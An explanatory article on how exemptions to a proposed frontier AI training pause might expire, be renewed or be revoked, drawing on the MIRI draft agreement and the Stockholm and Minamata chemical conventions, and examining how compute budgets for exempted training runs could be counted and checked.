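# Expiry, renewal and revocation of exemptions to a frontier AI training pause

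## Exemptions to a training pause and the ways they end

A training pause is a binding rule that forbids anyone to train AI systems above a stated size or capability. An exemption permits a named company, laboratory or state (the holder) to carry out a training run that the pause would otherwise forbid. An exemption may expire on a set date, or the body that grants it (the authority) may renew, suspend or revoke it. The choice matters because a large run takes weeks or months, costs a great deal, and at every stage leaves files that people can copy and use.

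Those files hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large system has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training sets the weights. A program running on thousands of specialised chips repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Developers regularly save a copy of the weights and the state of the training program partway through, called a snapshot, and can restart training from it later.

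Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. The most detailed draft of a pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to run continuously for two years to reach it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many FLOP, so leading developers already exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the amount of computation used to train it, but they think nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

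That weakness of the measure is also the main reason for exemptions. A count of operations doesn't distinguish a program that reads medical scans from a general-purpose chatbot of the same size. The MIRI draft therefore names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates for "carve-outs". Safety evaluations probably have the strongest case, since some safety methods need testing on models as large as the ones that worry people. They are also the most awkward to exempt, because a large general model trained for safety research is the kind of model the pause is meant to prevent.

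### The law in December 2026

No publicly known treaty or statute in force in early December 2026 forbids AI training runs above a stated size. The US and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (November 2026).

Several recent texts on AI oversight do not impose a pause. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in September, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that it does not legally require the signers to change what they do. The same month, twenty-two political leaders called for common standards and a possible new institution under the United Nations. Their call is not binding either, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier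 AI models* (2026) lists neither the United States nor China among the signatories. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a treaty, which the European Union ratified in May. The Korean outlet OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절* reported in September that the United States has signed but not ratified the convention, that China has not joined it, and that it has no provision for monitoring AI research and development.

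Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, published an outline on 30 November for legislation that would slow development, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Companies have also delayed training runs voluntarily. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January. A company needs no exemption from a voluntary pause because it can lift the pause whenever it likes.

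The rules on exemptions below are therefore proposals, and any account of how they would work in practice is reasoning from their wording.

### Four endings

An exemption can end, or stop having effect, in four ways:

- **Expiry:** the exemption ends under its own terms, and nobody has to decide anything.
- **Refusal of renewal:** the holder asks for an extension and the authority says no.
- **Suspension:** the authority orders a temporary stop, and the exemption continues to exist.
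- **Revocation:** the authority ends the exemption before its expiry.

In a hypothetical case, a pause forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The authority grants a company an exemption to train a medical model between 1 January and 30 June, with a total compute budget of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Chip failures slow the run, which reaches 2 × 10^24 FLOP at the end of March. If it continued without interruption, it would reach 4 × 10^24 FLOP by 30 June.

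| Ending | Event | The company | The weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 30 June arrives | Must stop, after its full six months | A snapshot at four-fifths of the budget, unfinished but probably usable |
| Refusal of renewal | The company asks in April for three more months; the authority refuses in May | Must stop on 30 June, but has some warning and a decision to contest | The same snapshot, perhaps with official doubts about it |
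| Suspension | On 31 March the model fails a safety test; the authority orders a halt | Keeps its exemption, pays for idle chips and waits | A snapshot at two-fifths of the budget, from which the run can resume |
| Revocation | On 31 March the model fails the same test; the authority ends the exemption | Loses three months and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its allowance | The same snapshot, with no lawful way to finish it |

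Suspension and revocation both halt training at first. After a suspension, the company may be allowed to resume under the same exemption, but after a revocation it has to apply for a new one. A suspended exemption can also expire. For example, if training is halted on 31 March and the suspension lasts until July, an exemption due to end before July will expire while the company waits for a decision, unless a rule pauses its term during the suspension.

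In every row, the company still has a model trained with more computation than the pause allows. Even the March snapshot used twice the limit. Ending the exemption stops further training but leaves the existing model file intact. The drafts differ on whether the pause also forbids running the model, selling access to it or publishing it.

### What the draft agreements provide

The MIRI draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China, which would initially make up its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work and is the draft's closest equivalent to the authority described above. Article IV allows anyone to do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training,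 which is further training of a model after its initial training. This limit mainly concerns models that already existed when the agreement took effect.

Under the fourth paragraph of Article IV, the Technical Body may authorise carve-outs for activities that the Director-General deems safe, and either member of the Council may veto the decision. A carve-out can either permit runs above 10^24 FLOP under the Technical Body's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored band. Only the first kind is an exemption from the prohibition.

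Article IV also allows the Technical Body to pause one run or a whole class of runs if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the Technical Body deems it safe to proceed. The article defines neither "worrisome" nor "safe" and sets no time limit on the pause. This power appears among the rules for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Read literally, those rules also cover exempted runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under a neighbouring clause, a state that discovers an unauthorised run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the Technical Body's approval.

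Article III also gives the Director-General an emergency power to change the FLOP thresholds immediately where delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, so it ends then if the two governments cannot agree. An emergency change could affect a run that began lawfully. For example, a laboratory might have approval for 5 × 10^23 FLOP when the Director-General lowers the prohibition threshold to 10^23 halfway through the run. The draft does not settle whether the old approval survives.

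The draft also differs from its predecessor in what happens when officials do not respond. *Article IV* on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has the same 10^22 and 10^24 figures and almost the same power to pause a worrisome run. For runs between the two figures, however, thirty days without a response from the agency counted as approval. The agency could extend this deadline as often as it liked by giving notice, and a state's only recourse was to appeal against excessive delay. The November 2025 text instead requires written approval of a monitored run from both United States and Chinese inspectors present at the training facility, so the run cannot start if either side refuses or does not respond. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, keeps the requirement that both sides approve.

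The rule for exemptions also changed. The earlier text required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. The later text lets the Technical Body decide, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. This process is quicker if neither country objects.

An older proposal has no exemptions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also starts with a ban at 10^24 FLOP, with a regulated band beginning at 10^21. Its ban is broader, since states would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the limit. The parties would review the threshold at least once a year, and an international agency could lift it given compelling evidence that the agency could build and deploy human-level and superhuman AI safely. If negotiators added an exemption to this treaty, the company in the invented case would be in unlawful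 possession of its own weights as soon as the exemption expired. Under the MIRI draft, the company could probably keep them, because Article IV restricts training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a model able to do catastrophic harm merely by running would also call for controls on use, which their framework mostly leaves out.

### What the MIRI draft leaves open

Article IV gives its carve-outs no expiry date, no test for renewal and no rule on the weights. The later articles do not fill the gap:

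- Article XI lets one state raise a concern about another, with five days for a reply. It offers a company nothing.
- Article XII covers sanctions and, as a last resort, force.
- Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models trained within the limits, so as to inform the thresholds. It does not make a pass the condition of anyone's permission.
- Article XIV provides for review conferences every three years, which examine the agreement as a whole.
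- Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration and requires twelve months' notice from a state that leaves. The departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the article has no corresponding rule for weights.

The draft is an example and leaves many details to annexes, so the omission may just be a detail left for later. It would still matter, because each Council member may veto any decision of the Technical Body, and the draft sets no deadline for the veto. Suppose an American company holds an open-ended exemption for a training run. If the Technical Body decided to revoke it, the United States could veto the revocation and the run would continue. If the exemption instead expired on 30 June, the company would need a new decision to continue, and China could veto that decision. An expiry date thus shifts the advantage from the government that wants the run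 to the government that fears it, so there is good reason to expect hard bargaining over this seemingly clerical detail.

A company whose exemption has ended may still hold the weights of a model that had already completed its initial training. As written, Article IV would apparently allow the company to keep modifying that model in runs below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. The drafters probably did not intend this.

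### The end of the pause itself

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses how the pause itself might end, as distinct from an exemption to it, and notes that this question has received little attention. He assumes a compute limit like MIRI's and distinguishes a relaxation condition, under which the parties raise the limit, from a termination condition, under which the agreement ends permanently. He surveyed comparable agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the START arms treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and voiding the whole treaty. They mainly regulate how a single state may leave.

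Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw on four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. Scher and colleagues want a much longer halt, potentially lasting decades, and argue that five years might not be enough to solve the technical problems. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a record of several years' success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

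When a pause expires, everyone may train, but when an exemption expires, the ban applies to its holder again. Deadlock among governments therefore leads to more training if a pause is expiring and less if an exemption is. A negotiator who likes fixed terms for exemptions out of caution should dislike them for the pause. Relaxing the pause can also make an exemption unnecessary. If the parties raised the limit to 10^25 FLOP in May, the medical run in the example would no longer need one. The safety tests that the exemption required might then no longer apply, unless they had another legal basis.

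Some of Finke's reasoning probably applies to exemptions, though only by analogy. He rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, because a date is easy to check but is weak evidence that the danger has passed. He also expects developers who foresee the end of the agreement to spend its last months preparing to expand, and outsiders to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. An exemption holder with six weeks and a third of its compute budget left would have similar motives, and might also rush its training run. Negotiators who wanted a tested example of such deadlines would have to look outside AI, for instance to the Stockholm and Minamata conventions on hazardous chemicals.

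## How the Stockholm and Minamata conventions end and extend exemptions

Two treaties on hazardous chemicals already have working rules for ending and extending exemptions. The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down slowly and spread far from their source. The Minamata Convention, in force since 2017, phases out mercury in a range of products and industrial processes. Both legally bind their members (the "parties") but let a party continue a banned use for a limited time. Each treaty's Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all members held roughly every two years, decides whether a party can have more time.

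Both conferences decided their first requests for more time in 2025. South Korea asked under Stockholm, and Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked under Minamata, and all four got an extension. The sample is small and includes no refusals, but most of the requests shrank between filing and decision, and a negotiator can probably learn more from how they shrank than from the result.

### Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention

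When the Conference adds a chemical to the Stockholm Convention's annexes, it can list uses in the entry that may continue for a time, called specific exemptions. Article 4, which the convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* reprints in full, governs how these exemptions end or are extended.

A state registers for one or more of the listed exemptions by writing to the Secretariat, the convention's permanent office. It doesn't need anyone's approval. A public register lists the types of exemption, the parties that hold each one and the expiry dates. Unless a party names an earlier date, its registration expires five years after the convention takes effect for the chemical in question, so a party that registers late gets less time.

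The Conference can also set a period other than five years when it lists a chemical. In 2025 it banned medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of plastic additives, but let some uses continue until as late as 2041, including certain replacement parts and coatings for defence equipment. Such late dates make renewal less necessary, because the parties negotiate the length of an exemption when they adopt the ban. This may help to explain why nobody asked for an extension in the convention's first twenty years.

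A party that wants more time must send the Secretariat a report justifying its "continuing need" for the exemption. The Conference may then extend the exemption by up to five years, taking due account of the special circumstances of developing countries and economies in transition. Article 4 doesn't define "continuing need" or limit the number of extensions.

The party may also withdraw its exemption at any time by written notice, effective on a date it chooses. The Stockholm Convention Secretariat's *Expiration and Withdrawal* describes only two ways for an exemption to end, expiry and withdrawal. Article 4 gives the Conference no power to cancel a registration early, so it offers no model for revocation.

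The last paragraph of the article permanently bars new registrations for a particular type of exemption once no party is registered for it.

The Conference has adopted a calendar for extension requests, which counts back from the last meeting before the exemption expires:

| Time before the meeting | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 months | The party submits its report |
| 11 months | The Secretariat circulates the report to all parties and observers |
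| 6 months | Parties and observers send in other relevant information |
| 5 months | The Secretariat passes that information to all parties, translated where necessary |
| 3 months | The Secretariat circulates its own review, which covers technology, costs, alternatives and ways of controlling emissions |

The Conference then has to decide at the meeting, before the exemption expires. Since meetings are about two years apart, a party may have to file much more than twelve months before the exemption expires.

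### South Korea's fire-fighting foam

South Korea held exemptions for two groups of "forever chemicals", PFOA and PFOS, in foam for fighting liquid-fuel fires. The exemptions covered foam in installed systems, both fixed and mobile, and would have expired on 2 June 2026. The last meeting before that date opened on 28 April 2025, and extension requests were due twelve months before the meeting. Korea therefore had to predict by late April 2024 that it would need more time, when about twenty-five months, or two-fifths of a normal five-year term, remained.

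The Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register* gives the dates for Korea's requests. The Secretariat circulated them with supporting reports on 8 May 2024. Guatemala, Nigeria, Myanmar, the European Union and Peru sent information between July and October. The parties received revised requests from Korea on 10 December, and Korea supplied further information on 27 December. The Secretariat sent out its review on 24 January 2025. So all five replies predated the version the Conference decided on. The calendar has no second round of comments when a holder changes its request.

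Korea requested the extension because it had taken a national decision to replace the foams but had not finished doing so, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Many delegates had reservations about further use of PFOA and about the precedent. A smaller negotiating group discussed limiting the scope or length of the extension and making sure that it applied only to Korea. The European Commission had already proposed that the EU accept the request if the extension applied only to Korea, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)50* (2025) shows.

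The Conference adopted decision SC-12/1 on 2 May, the same day the smaller group took up the matter, and extended both exemptions by four years, to 2 June 2030. Korea later had the meeting's report amended to record that it had originally asked for 2031, a year more than it received. Korea learned the outcome thirteen months before the old expiry date, so it would have had time to prepare if the Conference had refused. The Stockholm Convention website lists no other use of the process so far.

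### Article 6 of the Minamata Convention

The Minamata Convention's written rules are stricter than Stockholm's. Its annexes give each product or process a phase-out date, which was 2020 for the products in the 2025 dispute. A party can register an exemption from that date. According to the Secretariat's summary of Article 6 in *Extension of exemptions pursuant to article 6 of the Convention* (2025), the exemption expires five years after the phase-out date unless the party chose a shorter period. The Conference may extend it only once for each product and phase-out date, by five years or a shorter period if the party requests one.

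These rules allow five years and a single five-year extension, so an exemption must end within ten years of the phase-out date. If the phase-out date was 2020, the exemption must end by 2030, even if the holder registered late or has good reasons for needing more time.

Paragraph 6 of the article lists what the Conference must take into account when it decides on an extension:

- (a) a report from the party that justifies the extension and describes what it has done, and plans to do, to eliminate the need for the exemption as soon as feasible;
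- (b) available information, including on alternatives that use no mercury or less of it;
- (c) activities planned or under way for the environmentally sound storage of mercury and disposal of mercury waste.

The Conference must take "due account" of these matters, but the text doesn't require a party to satisfy any of them, which turned out to matter.

The Minamata Convention, like Stockholm, lets a party withdraw its exemption at any time. No party to Minamata had done so by July 2025, which isn't surprising, since a party has little reason to give up an exemption that is no burden to keep.

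### The requests of November 2025

The Minamata parties met in Geneva from 3 to 7 November 2025, eight weeks before their product exemptions were due to expire. They had no timetable for extension requests, so the Secretariat had improvised a deadline of 8 September, working back from a general rule that documents must be ready six weeks before a meeting.

In July, Thailand asked to extend its exemptions by five years for six categories of product: switches and relays, four kinds of lamp, and measuring devices such as thermometers. The Minamata Convention's *Request to extend the exemptions pursuant to paragraph 6 of article 6* (2025), which is Thailand's submission, attributes most of the delay to unfinished regulation. Thailand had published an industrial standard in 2024, but it still had to create customs codes for the products, hold another public hearing, prepare its testing laboratories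 and issue a ministerial regulation. It also wanted time to test alternatives. Its figures suggest that domestic manufacturers had little need for mercury, since only one of the 45 factories it linked to switches and fluorescent lamps used mercury as a raw material.

Bangladesh asked for nine categories until 2030. In its submission, which the Secretariat published under the same title, the government acknowledged that it lacked information on alternatives because of financial constraints (criterion (b)). It also had too little data on its mercury stocks, so storage and disposal remained "a challenge" (criterion (c)). It had applied to one of the convention's funding programmes for a project to assess stocks and promote alternatives, but did not get the money. Its plans for the extra five years included a baseline survey.

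At the meeting itself, India asked for another five years for six categories, saying it needed more time to apply the phase-out in rural and remote regions.

The African Group, which negotiates for the African parties, objected that the requests did not meet the convention's criteria. It proposed sending the three countries to the Implementation and Compliance Committee, which deals with parties that struggle to meet their obligations. Switzerland, Uruguay and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, supported the idea, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 November 2025* (2025). Referral would probably have let the exemptions expire and made the three governments answerable for any mercury products still on their markets. The United States replied that the Conference should decide on the requests itself.

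IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, argued that governments had had more than enough time. In a statement published among its *Interventions*, it added that some of the countries asking had also received money for the phase-out. More seriously, it alleged that some countries were importing mercury under exemptions and exporting mercury to places where small-scale miners use it to extract gold. It named no country, but any system that lets one user keep buying what others may not carries this risk.

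The president of the meeting asked the three governments to consult their critics. Two days later Bangladesh had submitted a revised request and India promised one for that evening, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025* (2025) records. The Conference then granted all three in decision MC-6/7. The public register of the Minamata Convention shows how far each request had moved:

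| Party | First request | Exemptions now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Nine categories to 2030, six of them for manufacture and export as well as import | Import only: high-pressure mercury lamps to 2027; switches and relays to 2028; batteries, and pesticides, biocides and antiseptics, to 2030 |
| India | Six categories for five more years | Four categories to 2030: switches and relays, high-pressure mercury lamps, antiseptics, measuring devices |
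| Thailand | Six categories to 2030 | The same six categories to 2030 |

Bangladesh gave up the most. Its original list included skin-lightening creams and other cosmetics containing mercury, at a meeting where the parties were agreeing to step up their efforts against those products. The final version dropped cosmetics, fluorescent lamps, measuring devices and every permission to manufacture or export. It also staggered the dates, whereas Bangladesh had first asked for 2030 for everything. Thailand gave up nothing, although its reasons were mostly delays within its own government.

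In the preamble to the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025), the Conference welcomes the additional information in the two revised requests, but it does not find that any of the three met the criteria. The African Group's objection therefore narrowed the permissions but did not set a standard that later applicants must meet.

The objection also led to a procedure. Under the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025), a party must file its request at least two months, and preferably six, before the last meeting prior to expiry. The Conference expects information on all three criteria for each product. The Secretariat may consult the applicant, but the decision provides for neither a Secretariat review of the evidence nor a comment period, and the Stockholm calendar includes both. A two-month minimum would leave critics little time to examine a request like Thailand's. The deadline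 also changes if the meeting is rescheduled. In November 2025 the parties set their next conference for June 2027, but the Zero Mercury Working Group's *Seventh Conference of the Parties of the Minamata Convention on Mercury* now gives the date as September 2027.

Most parties with exemptions did not request an extension. Of the thirteen with product exemptions in the Minamata register, ten had all of them lapse at the end of 2025: Argentina, Botswana, Canada, China, Eswatini, Ghana, Iran, Lesotho, Madagascar and Peru. Decision MC-6/7 also bars new exemptions from the 2020 phase-out dates for products. The decision covers only products, although *ZMWG summary and considerations on the outcome of COP 6* (2025), by the Zero Mercury Working Group, a coalition of campaign groups, applies the bar to industrial processes too. Five parties, including the United States, still hold exemptions until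 2030 for making chlorine and related chemicals with mercury.

Ten lapses out of thirteen are decent evidence that a fixed date can end exemptions without a dispute. They are weaker evidence that mercury use stopped, because the register records only when permission ended. Someone would have to inspect factories and markets to check whether the use continued.

### Reopening the ban on UV-328

In 2025 the Stockholm parties also faced a request that Article 4 doesn't cover. UV-328 is an additive that protects plastics and coatings from sunlight. The Conference banned it in 2023, with exemptions for uses such as vehicle parts and blood-collection tubes. Ethiopia asked for another exemption, for sealing tape and adhesives in aircraft. There was no existing exemption for that use to extend, so the Conference would have to amend the ban itself.

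The Stockholm Convention's expert review committee had expected aircraft makers to switch to alternatives to UV-328 before the ban took effect, but not all of them had. Many countries were waiting for aircraft that contained UV-328, and delivery could have put them in breach of the convention. Several parties had opted out of the ban altogether, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The case for the exemption rested mostly on these facts. Chile's delegate also made the broader argument that international environmental law depends on a willingness to adapt.

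Critics worried that if companies can get an exemption after a ban, they have less reason to give the expert committee their evidence beforehand. Some delegates also feared that the proposal would encourage anti-competitive practices. Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Krishnamurthy in *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* that reopening the decision put the convention's credibility in question. She thought the airlines' economic interests were behind the proposal and declined to blame Ethiopia. Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* raises a similar concern, that countries and industries may find it easier to treat a listing as not final.

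The Conference agreed to the exemption on 9 May 2025 but attached conditions that ordinary registrations under Article 4 do not carry. The exemption covers only use and must end by the end of 2030. Any party relying on it must report each year, as far as feasible, on quantities, applications and progress towards phase-out, and the expert committee will assess the reports. The Conference also "strongly urges" parties not to use the amendment procedure in this way again, though a later Conference could ignore this request.

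The criticism seems right about incentives. But if the Conference had refused, countries that needed the aircraft could have stayed outside the ban on UV-328 entirely. The Conference accepted a small, visible gap in the ban to avoid a larger one. It is too early to know whether that was wise, because it depends on whether a second industry tries the same route.

### What carries over to training runs

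These conventions don't bind anyone negotiating a training pause, so they are only an analogy, and their exemptions belong to states. A company that needs UV-328 can't register for itself and depends on its government to learn of the need and act on it. That is why South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment published a notice asking companies whether they use UV-328 and two groups of newly banned chemicals. A pause could work the same way, with each government applying on behalf of its laboratories. This would make a state responsible for every promise, but it would also turn a technical judgement about one laboratory's model into a diplomatic request from one government to others. So far, no such request has failed under either convention.

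The objectors could probably have blocked a request. Neither Conference has settled its voting rules, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's 2025 summaries for Stockholm and its *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) for Minamata. In practice, both look for consensus. At the same Minamata meeting, China alone held up a decision on mercury in plastics manufacture, according to the Zero Mercury Working Group. The expiry date thus gave the objectors leverage, as one would expect, and they used it to shrink the requests.

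The United States and China might not be as accommodating over AI. Switzerland loses very little if Thailand keeps using mercury switches until 2030, whereas the Chinese government might regard a large American training run as a direct threat. A request to extend an AI exemption could easily be refused outright, and the chemicals conventions provide no example of what a holder does after a refusal.

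The grounds for renewal carry over more easily to a training pause, though they are a little worrying. Korea and Thailand asked for more time mainly because they had not finished, and India's argument was similar. The medical company in the earlier example, delayed by chip failures, would give the same reason. Sometimes that reason is fair, but an authority that accepts it without asking why the work is late will reward holders that plan badly or delay on purpose. Minamata limits this problem by allowing only one extension, so the second deadline is final whatever the cause of the delay.

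Six-month exemptions would need a faster calendar than Stockholm's. Four of them could begin and end, one after another, between two meetings of a conference that meets every two years. If negotiators kept Stockholm's steps but divided the times by ten, since six months is a tenth of Stockholm's five-year exemption, the company would file 36 days before the decision. Outsiders would have about fifteen days to comment, and the authority's staff would have six days to turn the comments into a review. A permanent body with its own experts might manage that, though with difficulty.

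Even then, the medical training run would keep growing during the review, whereas Korea's foam changed little between the filing and the decision. The run was adding about 2 × 10^24 FLOP every three months, so in 36 days it would add roughly 0.8 × 10^24, or four-fifths of the pause's limit. The authority would have to require fresh test results just before the decision or halt training while it deliberated.

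The Stockholm rule that closes a type of exemption once no country is registered for it would probably work badly for a training pause. For chemicals, an empty register most likely means that everyone has found a substitute, so closing the exemption does little harm. But if no company holds an exemption for medical models, the last training run may simply have finished. A strict copy of the rule would bar a second company from starting in July because the first had stopped in June. Negotiators who wanted to keep the rule could apply it to a purpose after a review had found that developers could achieve it with smaller models.

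A pause would almost certainly face a request like the one for UV-328. Its drafters will fail to foresee some use of large models, and a year or two later a government will ask for an exemption, with a sympathetic case and an industry behind it. Limits on renewals would not prevent this if the agreement had no rules on new categories of exemption. The UV-328 decision required a narrow use, a fixed end and regular reports, and these conditions are a reasonable starting point. The Conference had to negotiate them from scratch under pressure, and it would be easier to write them into a pause at the outset.

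Minamata's third criterion, which requires a party that wants more time to explain what it is doing about the mercury left over, may be the most useful thing to borrow. A laboratory would similarly have to account for where every copy of the weights is and what will happen to them when the exemption ends. That account would be harder to trust. An inspector can weigh a stock of mercury, which grows only if someone adds to it, but a laboratory can copy a file of weights in minutes and still have the original to show the inspector. Bangladesh got its extension without knowing how much mercury it had, and an authority that extended a laboratory's exemption without knowing how many copies existed could lose track of them permanently.

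Both conventions measure their exemptions in calendar time. The Stockholm register has a column for expiry dates but none for quantities. This is acceptable when a use continues at a steady rate, because another year of using fire-fighting foam adds roughly another year's worth of pollution. It works less well for AI training, because a laboratory with an exemption until 30 June can double its chips in March and do about twice as much training in the remaining months.

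## Measuring an exemption by date, compute or test results

An authority that wanted a tighter limit than the end dates in the chemicals conventions could also end an exemption after a set amount of computation or when the model fails a test.

### How much training fits into sixty days

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

**FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds**

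Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. The same formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should estimate computation under the EU's AI Act. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

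Suppose a company has 50,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, which Scher and colleagues rate at 990 trillion operations per second each. At 40% utilisation, the chips together do about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. A training run using all of them would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in fourteen hours. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 29 days.

Suppose the authority wants to permit that run and allows sixty days, to leave room for breakdowns. If nothing breaks down, the company can do about 10^26 FLOP, twice what the authority intended. That is close to the frontier, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest runs to date at probably more than 10^26 FLOP. If the company also doubles its chips to 100,000, it can finish the intended run in fifteen days and reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP by day sixty.

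It may not need more chips, because the figure of 990 trillion is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on less precise 8-bit numbers. The MIRI estimate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation; with 16-bit numbers they would need four years. A company that doubled its chips and switched to 8-bit numbers could do roughly 4 × 10^26 operations in its sixty days, eight times the intended amount, without breaking any rule about dates.

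Anyone can check whether an end date has passed, but checking whether training stopped requires access to the chips or their records.

### What counts towards a compute budget

A compute budget removes the incentive to add chips, because a faster training run reaches the limit sooner. Germany's electricity allowances for nuclear plants worked similarly. Deciding what to count is difficult, since developing a model takes a lot of computation outside the main run.

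The MIRI draft and the Commission's guidelines both have rules for counting compute, but for different purposes. The guidelines are not binding, but they interpret a law in force. Unlike the draft, that law sets no limit on the size of a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and it gives the developer extra duties such as testing and security.

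The table uses three terms for common training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has written. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, usually larger model.

| Item | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Guidelines of the European Commission |
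|---|---|---|
| Number format | The actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher | Each operation counts once, in any format |
| Failed and repeated runs | Apparently count, because any process that optimises weights is a training run | Work that only taught the staff something need not count |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, except the training of separate models that score the attempts |
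| Synthetic data | Absent from the definition of a training run | Counts, including rejected samples, unless the data is public |
| Distillation | No rule on the larger model | The larger model's own training need not count |
| Later fine-tuning | A limit for each run | Added to the model's running total |
| Safety tests | Outside the definition if the weights do not change | Need not count |

The two rules mostly agree on number formats. Neither counts an 8-bit operation as less than one operation, so switching to 8-bit speeds up a run but doesn't allow it more operations. The rules may differ on 32-bit operations. If the MIRI conversion scales with the number of bits, a 32-bit operation counts as two operations under the draft and one under the guidelines.

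Computation lost to failures is harder to account for. Suppose a fault destroys three days of the company's work and the company restarts from a snapshot. Those three days used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the budget and five times the limit that applies to everyone else. Counting that computation would penalise the company for bad luck, but excluding it would let the company start ten runs, keep the best and report the other nine as failures. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's computation and requiring an itemised account. Counting everything seems right for an exemption, perhaps with a reserve of a tenth of the budget that the company could use only if its logs showed lost work.

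Under the Commission's rule on synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. But the rule exempts publicly available synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public material. A holder near its compute limit could therefore publish its synthetic data the day before training and leave out the computation used to generate it. The MIRI definition of a training run excludes generating data with a finished model, because this does not optimise any weights. A holder could have a model attempt a million tasks, save the successful attempts and train on them as ordinary data. That would achieve some of what reinforcement learning achieves, with less computation counted.

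Distillation matters under a pause because an exemption holder could use an existing large model as a teacher and pass much of its ability to a new model while using little of the compute budget. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* favours counting the compute used to train teacher models and cites the Commission as agreeing, but the Commission's final guidelines, published five months later, leave it out. That omission would be a serious gap in a pause, though it may be acceptable in a law that assigns paperwork and safety duties.

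The Commission's rule is better for later fine-tuning. It counts everything the developer does after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the total keeps growing. The MIRI limits apply to each run separately, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The 50,000 chips in the example would finish a run of that size in about eight and a half minutes, and 100 such runs, totaling 10^24 FLOP, in fourteen hours. Inspectors would presumably object, but the company could point to the text. A single budget covering the original weights and every later version would avoid this dispute.

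There is a good case for leaving safety tests out of the count. Otherwise a company could save budget for training by testing less.

### Who can check the count

The developer has the best records of its compute use and the strongest reason to undercount it. The Commission lets developers use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. On 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that margin is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly nine days of training for the company in the example and fifteen times the MIRI limit. The margin hardly matters for deciding whether a developer must notify the Commission, but it would make a compute budget very loose.

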